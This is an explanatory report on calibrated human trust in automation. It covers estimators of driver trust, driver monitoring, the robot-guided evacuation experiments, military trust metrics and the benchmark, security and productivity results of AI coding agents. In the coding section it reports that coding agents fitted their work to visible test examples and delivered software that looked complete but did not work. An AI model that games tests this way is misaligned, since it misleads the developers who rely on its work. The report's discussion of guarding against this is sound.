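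In two simulator studies with 54 people each, drivers who had more than 3.5 seconds made choices close to the best available by these ratings. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a collision, whatever the car suggested. The measure relies on people's own ratings, so a driver who underestimates a danger can still score well. The time limit matters for designers because even an attentive operator in Tempe would have had only two to four seconds, which is little time to weigh a percentage.

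### Estimating a driver's trust in real time

A car that knew how much its driver trusted it could adapt, for instance by asking a very trusting driver to take over earlier. It can't interrupt the driver with a questionnaire every minute, so researchers treat trust as a hidden state, a number that the car estimates from what it can observe. The estimate usually develops in a cycle:

1. The driver reports their trust, which gives a starting value.
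2. An update rule predicts how trust will change as road conditions change.
3. The car observes something related to trust, such as the driver's gaze or a press of the button that turns the automation on.
4. The estimator corrects its prediction to fit the observation, and the cycle returns to step 2.

A simple update rule comes from Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*:

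T(k + 1) = aT(k) + bd(k) + c

T is trust on a scale from 0 to 1, k counts the seconds, and the input d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The constants describe one driver: a is how much of the present trust carries over, b is the effect of a construction zone, and c is a steady drift. This rule for updating trust is a second-by-second version of the differential equation that Lee and Moray's pasteurisation data suggested. Similar equations describe perceived risk and workload. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below its own threshold, or workload is above its own threshold.

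Suppose a driver has a = 0.99, b = −0.003 and c = 0.008. Her trust settles at 0.8 on ordinary roads but falls towards 0.5 in a construction zone. If her decision depends only on trust and she takes over when it drops below 0.7, the model predicts that she will do so about 41 seconds after entering the zone.

Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to 16 people who drove a simulator and rated their trust, risk and workload at junctions. For 13 of them, the model was over 80% accurate in reproducing when they used the automation. But for three of those 13, the fitted model never crossed a threshold, so it predicted no change. In a stricter test on the seven drivers whom the model had described best, the researchers fitted it to the first half of a drive and predicted the second half. Accuracy exceeded 80% for four drivers and was 67%, 41% and 36% for the other three.

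This version follows only the road between self-reports. Other estimators use observations of the driver to correct the prediction. In 2021 Azevedo-Sa and colleagues did so with a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method, whose inputs included eye tracking, time spent using the automation and the car's true and false alarms. In its simplest form the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

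where K is larger when the observation is more reliable. If the rule predicts trust of 0.60, the driver's gaze suggests 0.80 and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 0.65.

*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) estimates a driver's trust and perceived risk as a range of possible values instead of a single number. Each second, the estimator moves the range according to the update rule and widens it to allow for influences the rule leaves out. It then removes values that don't fit what the driver is doing. For example, one participant was more likely to use the automation when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65, so when the automation is on, the estimator rules out some combinations of high perceived risk and low trust. Self-reports narrow the range further. If no values remain, the estimator refits the model at the next self-report.

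The simulator study tested this with 20 people, excluded five, and gives results for 14 of the other 15. For 11 of the 14, the range agreed with at least 75% of later self-reports. However, a wider range is more likely to agree with self-reports, and the width varied greatly between drivers. The range covered 38% of all possible states for one driver with a perfect score, but only 0.4% for another.

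The estimator can also predict whether a driver will be using the automation up to a minute later. Jeevanandam and Jain scored these predictions by how often the estimator gave a higher probability of use to a moment when the driver was using the automation than to one when the driver wasn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The estimator averaged 0.74 for predictions 15 seconds ahead and 0.82 for 60 seconds ahead, while a standard probabilistic method using the same driver models scored 0.72 and 0.76. Scores varied so much between drivers that gaps of this size could be due to chance.

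Three of the five excluded drivers had never switched between manual and automated driving during the first part of the test, so the method had no switches to learn from. This is a serious limitation because a driver who never turns the automation off may trust it too much.

Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *TRUCE-AV*. They recorded the gaze, facial expressions and heart rates of 31 people during two simulated rides and asked each person to rate their trust 17 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Their best model identified the rating with 94.4% accuracy. It probably wouldn't do nearly as well with a new driver. The researchers filled in trust values between the ratings, then cut the recordings into ten-second windows starting a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows share 99% of their data. They don't report keeping each person's data entirely in either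 the training set or the test set. If they didn't, the model could score well by matching test windows to almost identical ones in the training set.

A more basic limitation of Jeevanandam and Jain's experiments is that their simulated car could complete the whole route without an error, though they didn't tell the drivers this. Their models can therefore help predict when a driver will take over, but not whether the driver's trust follows changes in the car's reliability. Jeevanandam and Jain also call the car level 3, but in the 2025 study they told drivers to pay attention throughout, which is a requirement of level 2.

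### Whether driver monitoring corrects trust

Most driver monitoring systems measure attention rather than trust. In the Mountain View crash, Tesla's steering-wheel sensor did not reliably measure even attention, because it responded to force on the wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone. A camera that tracks gaze is a better check. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed one that sends an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

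A driver-monitoring camera can make an overtrusting driver watch the road without changing their opinion of the car. At level 2 this may be enough to prevent many crashes, because the driver has to watch the road however good the automation is. But a driver who is looking at the road may still not be ready to act, and the NTSB concludes from the research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

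Monitoring drivers' gaze could correct their trust indirectly, because drivers who watch the road see more of the car's mistakes. It could also make their trust less accurate if they rely on the alarm and look away until it sounds, which Tesla's three-minute delay made easy. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by having drivers estimate how often the car makes mistakes, before and after several weeks with a gaze monitor, and comparing the estimates with the car's logs.

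Another approach is to adapt the car to the driver's trust. Jeevanandam and Jain describe one driver with a trust of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, and another with a trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. They suggest giving the first driver more warning before a takeover, since very trusting drivers tend to take over poorly. This would compensate for overtrust without correcting it, and they have not tested it in a working car yet. The uncertainty display in the snow experiment did more to correct trust, because it gave drivers information about the car instead of a command to look up.

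### Distrust of driverless taxis

Public opinion leans towards distrust. Avetisyan and colleagues cite a survey in which 26% of respondents preferred a fully automated vehicle in 2021, down from 35% the year before. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one, up from 9% in 2024, and about six in ten said they would be afraid to.

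Waymo, the largest US driverless taxi service, has a much better safety record than those answers suggest. In 2025 its researchers compared 56.7 million miles driven without a person at the wheel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The company analysed its own record, but it had to report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the count.

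The record is less conclusive about deaths because they are rare. In the US, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. Even 56.7 million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about five per 100 million. Someone who worries mainly about being killed could therefore say that these miles alone don't show whether the vehicles are less deadly than human drivers, though far fewer serious crashes should also mean fewer deaths.

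Refusing to ride with Waymo because of its crash record would be undertrust. But the surveys cover self-driving vehicles in general, and how much people should trust one depends on whose vehicle it is. Waymo's figures are not evidence about a competitor's cars, or about a level 2 car that its owner calls self-driving. Some of the distrust may arise because people don't distinguish between these systems, which is a lack of functional specificity. If so, a survey that named the company and the city would get different answers.

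Old statistics may also contribute. Avetisyan and colleagues warned one group that self-driving vehicles had 9.1 accidents per million miles, against 4.1 for human drivers, with 0.36 and 0.25 injuries per accident. That works out to about 3.3 injuries per million miles for self-driving vehicles and 1.0 for human drivers. Waymo's later results showed the opposite. The reassuring version included the claim that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, which doesn't show how many of them an automated car would avoid.

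One smooth ride can raise trust more than either kind of statistic. But trust gained that way isn't warranted, even if its level happens to be right, because a far more dangerous service would also complete nearly every ride without a crash.

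## Robots and military teams

Passengers rarely see a driverless taxi fail, but researchers can stage a robot's failure and test whether people still rely on it afterward. In the best-known experiment of this kind, all the participants kept relying on the robot.

### The emergency guide robot

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had volunteers follow a robot to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. Half of the 26 people in the main experiment saw it navigate badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one.

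The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through was in another direction and was marked with exit signs.

All 26 participants followed the robot, although the researchers had expected the 13 who had seen it fail to ignore it. By the earlier calculation for clean records, 13 out of 13 is still compatible with about 21% of such people refusing to follow.

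Another 16 people took part in smaller exploratory studies of other failures. In some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In others, it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out. Robinette told R&D World that of the 42 participants across all the studies, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. The five who didn't follow it must all have been among the 16.

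### Overtrust or a reasonable guess

Wagner, one of the researchers, concluded that people think robots know more about the world than the robots actually do. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) lists emergencies and self-driving cars among the settings where overtrust may soon cause trouble.

But whether this was overtrust depends on what the robot could do. In the main experiment it pointed to a real exit, so people could use its advice. Georgia Tech also mentions research showing that people in fires sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, a habit that a guide robot is supposed to break.

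The smoke could also have led both groups to behave identically even if the failure had reduced trust a good deal. Suppose a volunteer first thinks the robot is 95% likely to know a way out, and lowers this to 70% after seeing it circle. If she thinks the smoky hallway is 60% likely to be passable, following the robot is the better choice either way. Finding a conference room is also a different job from pointing to an exit, so it was not absurd to judge the two separately. And some volunteers may have guessed that the researchers had staged the fire, in which case following the robot required little trust.

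However, the volunteers had recently walked in through the marked doorway and knew where it led. They had little evidence that the robot was good at evacuations beyond the label on its side. Relying on the robot is even harder to defend as a reasonable guess when it sent people to the dark room, because the error was easy to see and happened during the evacuation itself. Even so, most of the people sent there did not leave the way they had come in. That looks like overtrust, though the evidence comes from only a handful of people. The main result shows that people relied on the robot regardless of its record, which is worrying for designers but doesn't establish how much they trusted it.

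A later experiment suggests that people readily follow such robots in any case. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during a study with 112 unsuspecting people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. They report that 95.28% followed, which matches 101 of 106 people, so the percentage probably excludes a few participants. When nearly everyone follows the robot, an experiment can show little about how a past failure affects people's willingness to follow.

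The setting also changed the result. In the Georgia Tech team's earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that under time pressure the real robot became an "authority figure". In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) acknowledged that some of the team's experiments conflict with their account of trust, which they base on risk and ideas from game theory.

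### When a robot fails during the task

The operator of a remote robot can take control and hand it back many times, whereas Robinette's volunteers made one choice. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that drops in reliability affected people's trust and how often and when they switched the robot's autonomy mode. People's trust was more strongly related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. It is unclear whether their actions affected their trust or the reverse, since someone who distrusts a robot will also steer it more.

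Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust while people operated a robot, because a questionnaire given afterwards may mostly reflect the start or end of a run. They found that early drops in reliability lowered trust in a way that a questionnaire after the run largely failed to detect. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's performance, as in Lee and Moray's equation.

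If a robot new to a unit fails in its first few minutes and then works well, a survey at the end of the day may show no harm, even though operators spent much of the day doing work the robot could have done. This agrees with the Lebiere model's prediction that early failures do the most damage.

Desai's team also found that feedback about the robot's confidence in itself changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust. Such feedback may be enough for a designer who mainly wants operators to take over at the right moments.

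### What the meta-analyses found

In a 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots, Hancock and colleagues pooled correlations from 10 studies and experimental effects from 11. Trust was most strongly associated with the robot's performance and moderately associated with the environment. They found little evidence that the characteristics of the person mattered, though so few studies could easily have missed a small effect.

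Their 2021 update drew on many more. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, gives the update's correlations with trust as follows. The last column gives the square of each correlation, which is the share of the variation in trust it would account for.

| Factor | Correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
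| Robot's performance | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.65 | 36% |
| Robot's other attributes, such as transparency | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 20% |
| Person's ability | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 7% |
| Team | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.38 | 7% |
| Person's characteristics, such as readiness to trust | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 | 5% |
| Task | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 | 3% |

The two robot factors clearly come first, but the intervals of the other four overlap so much that their order could be due to chance. Kalluri gives the size of the meta-analysis as 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. The 142 is the sum of the studies listed for each factor, so it probably counts some studies more than once.

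Performance matters most, which is encouraging because trust should depend on performance. But a correlation of 0.60 doesn't show that trust is at the right level, for the reasons given earlier. The second row is less reassuring because a robot's attributes include features that make it seem human, which can raise trust without making the robot better at its job.

### The 2026 simulation

Kalluri used these figures to check a computer model in which teams of 2 to 10 simulated people and robots carry out tasks. Successes raise the people's trust and failures lower it. The model's correlations fell inside the published confidence intervals for four of eight factors. The order of the factors was much the same as in the meta-analysis, with a rank correlation of 0.833. This is a modest test, because the eight benchmarks contain only four different values. Transparency, warmth and communication,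 for example, all have a benchmark of 0.45, which is the figure for attributes as a group.

The robot's reliability accounted for 35% of the variation in trust and 93% of the variation in task success. Trust and performance diverged under some combinations of settings. The scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust, 73.2, although only 33.4% of tasks succeeded. The scenario in which trust was recovering from damage had the lowest trust, 38.2, and the highest productivity.

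Kalluri concludes from this that teams should track the gap between trust and capability separately from the amount of trust. That is sound advice, but the model can't show that real teams behave this way. In experiments, people generally place less trust in less reliable systems, so the high trust in a robot that fails two thirds of the time may well come from the model's rules.

Kalluri built the model so that one failure would hurt trust more than one success helped it, and attributes to Hancock's team an estimate that losses are about 1.5 times as large as gains. Over whole scenarios, however, simulated losses were unexpectedly only 0.07 to 0.55 times as large as gains, because successes and trust repair had time to make up for failures. So failures need not ruin trust permanently if people keep working with the robot, but Lee and See point out that people who distrust a machine tend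 not to keep using it.

### Neglect time

Neglect time is how long an operator leaves a robot unsupervised. Olsen and Goodrich, who developed the idea around 2003, were mainly interested in how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Comparing that limit with the actual neglect time, both measured in seconds, is a way to check whether the operator's trust is calibrated.

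Suppose a search robot can explore an open floor for 60 seconds before it needs new instructions, and giving them takes 15 seconds. It then needs the operator's attention for

15 / (15 + 60) = 20%

of the time, so one person could run five such robots. An operator who goes back to each robot after 25 seconds spends 37.5% of her time on it and can manage only two. If she has no other reason to look, she seems to undertrust the robots. An operator who stays away for two minutes leaves each robot stuck or wandering for half of that time, which suggests overtrust.

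The limit also changes with the surroundings. In rubble, the same robot might need help every 10 seconds. Someone who leaves it alone for 40 seconds in both places undertrusts it on the open floor and overtrusts it in the rubble, though their average trust across the two places could look about right.

Workload can distort neglect time, as it does other behavioural measures. An operator with eight robots may leave each one alone for two minutes because she can't reach it sooner, even if she is worried about all eight.

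### How trust became a military requirement

US defence officials have treated soldiers' trust in autonomous systems as a problem since at least 2012. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI made "warfighter trust" one of its tenets, which it planned to achieve through training, testing and monitoring. That wording could encourage developers to seek as much trust as possible. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, however, reports experimental evidence that US service members can be sceptical of working beside AI, and that their willingness to do so depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations.

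MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, made an early attempt to turn calibrated trust into engineering requirements. In the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) observe that published advice on teaming rarely reaches working systems. They condensed that advice into general requirements under ten themes, one of which is calibrated trust.

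Two of these requirements bear directly on how far operators depend on a machine:

- The system should show its information sources, how credible or uncertain they are, and the limits of the technology.
- People must be able to stop the machine, redirect it, change its level of autonomy or override it.

The first comes under calibrated trust and the second under what the guide calls directability. The second matters because an operator who correctly stops trusting a machine needs a way to act on that judgement.

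Developers are supposed to adapt the general requirements to their own system by interviewing at least three to five experienced users in each role, for about 90 minutes each. For a rescue drone, an engineer might turn the first requirement into a rule that the screen must show the age of the drone's last position fix and highlight any fix more than five seconds old.

An inspector could check that rule in a few minutes. The guide also has a group of requirements under the heading "Prevent Under and Over Reliance". Checking whether a design meets them requires watching people use the drone, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

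### The Institute for Defense Analyses' metrics

In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021), Wojton, Vickers and colleagues set out what a test of a human-machine team should record. They work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon. They call a person and a machine a team only if both pursue the same goal, affect the situation and coordinate what they do.

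Their metrics cover capability (what the team could do before the test), interaction (how its members worked together) and performance (the results). Trust falls under interaction, both as one of the person's judgements and as a property of the whole team. Reliance falls under performance, and applies to machines as well as people. For example, a machine that waits for a person to confirm every target is relying on that person, perhaps too much.

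Wojton and colleagues give the example of a drone that finds survivors in a collapsed building, a ground robot that pulls them out and a medic who treats them. Testers who counted only the survivors would miss weaknesses in the team. If the medic never questions where the drone searches, the team can still score perfectly in a test where the drone happens to be right. But nobody will catch the mistake the first time the drone overlooks a room.

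The framework lists what to measure but puts trust and capability in separate places, so testers still have to compare the two. A team can score well on both even if the medic doesn't know when to doubt the drone.

### The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation

In 2023, the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). The university describes it as the first such centre with a nongovernmental leader. It is meant to serve every branch of the armed forces and to test systems in live, virtual and mixed settings with people involved.

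*Expanded Vocabulary Research* (2026) quotes CaTE's definition of calibrated trust as a process in which people's interactions with a machine move towards an ideal state, where they trust it an appropriate amount given its strengths and weaknesses. Lee and See use calibration to mean the match at a given time, rather than the process of reaching it. CaTE's definition fits training well, since soldiers have to keep adjusting as software changes. It doesn't specify how much trust is "appropriate", so testers need a threshold like the one the customs firm worked out, though the stakes in military testing are far higher.

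In April 2025 the Software Engineering Institute published CaTE's guidebook, by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice, for people who develop and test autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It covers the weapon's reliability as well as its operators. Companion guides explain how to design human-machine teams and how to test how well people and AI work together. The emphasis on the weapon is sensible, because testers can't judge whether a soldier trusts a weapon the right amount until they know what it can do.

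### How the Army laboratory tested soldiers

An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey was given the job of measuring soldiers' trust in armed systems. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how it collected data from 114 soldiers at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | They played through two missions without robots, then with those the Army might have in 2030 and 2040 |
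| Drone demonstration | 10 | They handled four drone systems, saw live fire and heard why failures occurred |
| Virtual environment | 26 | They used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | They tried new systems against an opposing force, with simulated munitions |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | They used a four-legged robot and AI planning tools in platoon exercises |
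| Live fire | 24 | Eighteen dropped training rounds from drones and six trained with an armed four-legged robot |

In the force-on-force exercises, 11 members of one platoon answered trust questionnaires before and after training with a drone, then again after platoon and company missions. Researchers also lived alongside soldiers for a month and recorded them with body cameras and microphones.

The live-fire event came closest to a test of calibration. The laboratory put the 18 drone users into three groups whose drones performed with different degrees of success, to check whether trust followed performance. But the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users aligned its gun sight and finished a round of practice. Even if the equipment had worked, groups of about six would have revealed only very large differences.

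The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones came mostly from civilians or from young personnel with little experience of operations. Soldiers compared the machine with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as providing covering fire and not shooting their own side. Mezzacappa and colleagues then looked for groups of answers that varied together, and found four. The first three were about following the mission plan, danger and negligence, and how the machine compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, since its questions were positive about trust but counted against it. They concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, and attributed this to some confusing questions that asked two things at once.

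Given that result, nobody should yet use the scores to decide whether soldiers trust a weapon too much. A different questionnaire may be more useful. In *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, Mezzacappa (2025) describes asking 22 soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report. They gave percentages for a human target, a robot and a vehicle at different stages of an attack. A smaller pilot compared strict and permissive rules for opening fire.

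Such answers are in the same unit as the system's accuracy. If a soldier requires 95% confidence before acting, but the system is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95%, she will act on wrong identifications four times as often as she meant to accept. The remedy is to fix the system's confidence scores rather than change her standard.

Soldiers also told the laboratory what they wanted from autonomous weapons. They most often asked for something simple and reliable that wouldn't slow the unit down, and they also wanted kill switches and a display of the system's status. One wrote, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". The kill switches and status display overlap closely with MITRE's requirements, although the soldiers were asking more for control than for help in judging the machine.

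### Whether trust from a test range fits combat

Opponents of this approach can object that no test range reproduces combat. In the Army's live-fire event, the drones dropped training rounds on stationary targets. A real enemy moves, jams signals and studies the system to learn how to fool it. A soldier whose trust matches the drone's record on the range may therefore trust it too much when an enemy is trying to make it fail.

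Roff and Danks made a related argument in 2018. According to a summary in *Principles into Practice*, they accept that trust based on predictable behaviour may suit simple tools, but hold that war is too changeable for it. They argue that soldiers would need something closer to trust in another person, which rests on understanding that person's values, beliefs and dispositions. A soldier probably could not gain that understanding of a machine whose dispositions come from training data and can change with an update.

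People, like the drone, may behave differently in combat. People in the Georgia Tech team's simulations distrusted a faulty robot, while a different group followed one when there was smoke and an alarm, so trust scores from a calm exercise may not predict what soldiers do under fire. Research methods can make those scores even less predictive. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a field study in which cadets gave spoken orders to a four-legged robot that a researcher was secretly steering. The cadets' trust may have matched the researcher's skill at following orders, and a robot that had to interpret the orders alone could deserve much less trust.

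CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommends testing systems under real-world conditions, including harsh and changing environments and unusual cases, and checking any simulation before relying on it. The Army laboratory took a step in this direction by building the errors it had seen in exercises into its virtual environment. Harder tests help more with faults that testers can foresee than with an enemy's new trick, because the enemy will exploit whichever weakness the tests missed.

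Soldiers' trust in a system should vary with conditions, so they need to know which conditions the tests covered and notice when they have left them. If a drone's targeting was 98% correct in clear weather without jamming, that figure supports trust only in those conditions. MITRE's requirement that a system show its limits helps soldiers know when the figure applies, provided that the system can detect jamming.

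CNAS also recommends that testing never stop, so units could keep counting errors after deployment. If a drone that scored 98% on the range gets five of its first 50 identifications in combat wrong, the range figure almost certainly no longer applies, since a drone with 98% accuracy would get five or more wrong only about one time in 300. But errors may be hard to count, because after a strike there may be nobody who can establish what the target was.

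## How much trust AI coding tools deserve

Cruise control holds a speed and an alarm reports one condition, so engineers can list nearly everything either should do. An AI coding agent uses a language model to write, run and revise code with little supervision, and people can ask it for almost any program. Even a request for a login page has thousands of acceptable answers, and the person asking may not have thought about how they differ.

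Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Mapping the Trust Terrain* that the same prompt can produce different code each time, which makes it harder to judge how far to trust the model.

The models behind AI coding tools change every few months. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, and the first systems tested on it, built on GPT-4, resolved about 1.7% of them. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the best agents resolved more than 50% of the issues in a curated version, SWE-bench Verified, by late 2024 and more than 70% by late 2025. Anyone who still judges a coding tool by how it performed in 2024 is judging a system that has largely been replaced.

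Trust is easier to calibrate in AI coding tools than in automated cars because developers can test the output before anyone relies on it. A developer can run a new function a thousand times before any customer does, while nobody can test in advance how a car will respond to the particular pedestrian it meets tonight.

### Passing tests and passing review

Most measures of correctness count how often an agent's code passes tests. To see what such counts leave out, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the automated tests.

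That figure is adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. They also reviewed human-written patches that their projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. Some of the rejected AI patches were merely untidy, while others didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else.

The newest agent in the study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, so the results don't show how often maintainers would accept the work of current agents. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. Still, a manager who takes a benchmark score of 70% to mean that an agent will resolve 70% of the team's tickets will probably trust the agent too much.

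Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that benchmark tests often come from one change to a project, so they may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked.

Agents do much worse when they have to keep building on their own code. In *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026), each task is a series of steps, and an attempt succeeds only if the agent gets every step right. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but succeeded in only 18.5% of its attempts. No model succeeded in more than 8.8% of attempts at one group of tasks, in which the agent builds a system and then changes how that system behaves release by release.

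An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get ten steps in a row right about 35% of the time. A developer who checks the code after every step can catch a mistake before it spoils later steps. An agent may therefore deserve a good deal of trust for a single step but very little when it works unsupervised for a month.

An agent can also write code that works on the tests it has seen but on little else. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other AI agents to order. The coding agents tended to fit their work to the visible examples, and delivered software that looked complete but didn't work. A team can guard against this by hiding some of its tests from the agent.

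### Code that works but isn't secure

A program can pass every functional test and still let an attacker in. For example, a tool that imports documents may handle ordinary archives correctly but let a specially made one write files outside the intended folder. Customers are unlikely to notice until someone exploits the flaw.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often coding agents leave security holes. They removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and had agents rewrite it. The missing code was a function, a whole file or a large part of the program, and the instructions described what it should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked, and then whether it withstood attacks.

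Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results from six leading agents worked. But the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1% of tasks. So at most about a third of any agent's working programs were also secure. On an earlier benchmark of 105 C and C++ tasks, described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the best agent scored a similar 23.8%.

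Wu and colleagues looked for difficult vulnerabilities that human programmers had introduced in real projects, so their figures don't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. On a different set of 48 tasks, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, produced working code 94.2% of the time and secure code 87.1% of the time. The choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap between 25% and 87%, and a company's own rate of secure code could fall inside or outside that range.

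In the 48-task study, neither rerunning the agent nor asking it for secure code reliably produced code that was both secure and working. Six of the tasks came out insecure in all five sessions. Asking for secure code raised the share of secure results to 91.2% but lowered the share that worked to 88.8%, so the share that were both secure and working rose by only about one percentage point, to 87.9%.

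How much trust a coding agent deserves also depends on the code already in the project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave agents the same task and description, and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. All five agents' code was much less secure when the existing code was insecure. A firm with an old, carelessly written system therefore has reason to trust an agent less than a firm with a clean system does, even if both use the same model.

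*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites early research in which about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions were vulnerable in situations where security mattered. Agents have since become far better at writing code that works, and developers who see that improvement may assume that security has improved as much. Passing functional tests is weak evidence that code is secure, so a team needs separate security tests before it trusts an agent with anything exposed to the internet.

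### How success varies by task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete tasks for the company's own researchers without help.

| Task | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |
| Any task that would take a person two to four hours | 46% |
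| Any task that would take a person four to eight hours | 35% |

A researcher who expected 46% on everything would undertrust the agent by 33 points when it monitors a training run and overtrust it by 21 points when it writes serving code. The comparison is rough, because the figures for types of work may cover tasks of different lengths than the 46% figure does, but it shows why functional specificity matters so much here. Operators of the pasteurisation plant could judge each controller separately because each was a separate machine. A coding agent does all its jobs through the same window and in the same fluent style, so a developer can't tell from its manner when it has moved from a job it does well to one it usually fails.

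People seem able to trust a tool for some tasks and not others. Khati and colleagues give the example of a developer who trusts a model to write boilerplate code but hesitates to use it to generate tests. It is harder to judge correctly which tasks the tool does well. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an agent did worst on the tasks where the researchers expected it to do best, which were the most similar to their earlier experiments. Those experiments used clean, benchmark-like problems, while the engineers in the new study worked under realistic conditions.

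Success rates also change quickly. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), the company cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. Even so, a researcher who carefully measured an agent's success rate in spring would have had to measure it again by autumn.

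An agent with a low success rate can still be worth using if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose an engineer needs three hours to write serving code by hand, and 30 minutes to review the agent's version and catch every failure. Trying the agent first saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in six, so a 25% success rate is enough. If the review takes an hour, the agent has to succeed more than one time in three, so at 25% the engineer is better off writing the code herself.

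Agents also differ in how consistently they succeed at the same task. *Multi-step SWE* gave each model four attempts at each of 69 tasks. The last column shows the share of attempts that succeeded, counting only tasks the model solved at least once.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once | Success rate on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 58% |
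| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 37% |

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 have almost the same average, but a developer who has seen Fable 5.1 solve a task has more reason to expect it to do so again. Gemini 4 Argon solved more tasks at least once than Fable 5.1 did, though any given try usually failed. With a good automatic test, a developer could run Gemini 4 Argon four times and keep whichever version passed. Without such a test, the inconsistency is only a drawback. The samples are small (Fable 5.1's 72% is 49 successes in 68 attempts), so the ranking could change with other tasks.

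### What the productivity trials found

AI tools slowed developers down in the best-known trial of whether they save time. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who listed real tasks they planned to do. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

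In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison recounts that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, it took about 119 with it, and the developer thought it had taken about 80.

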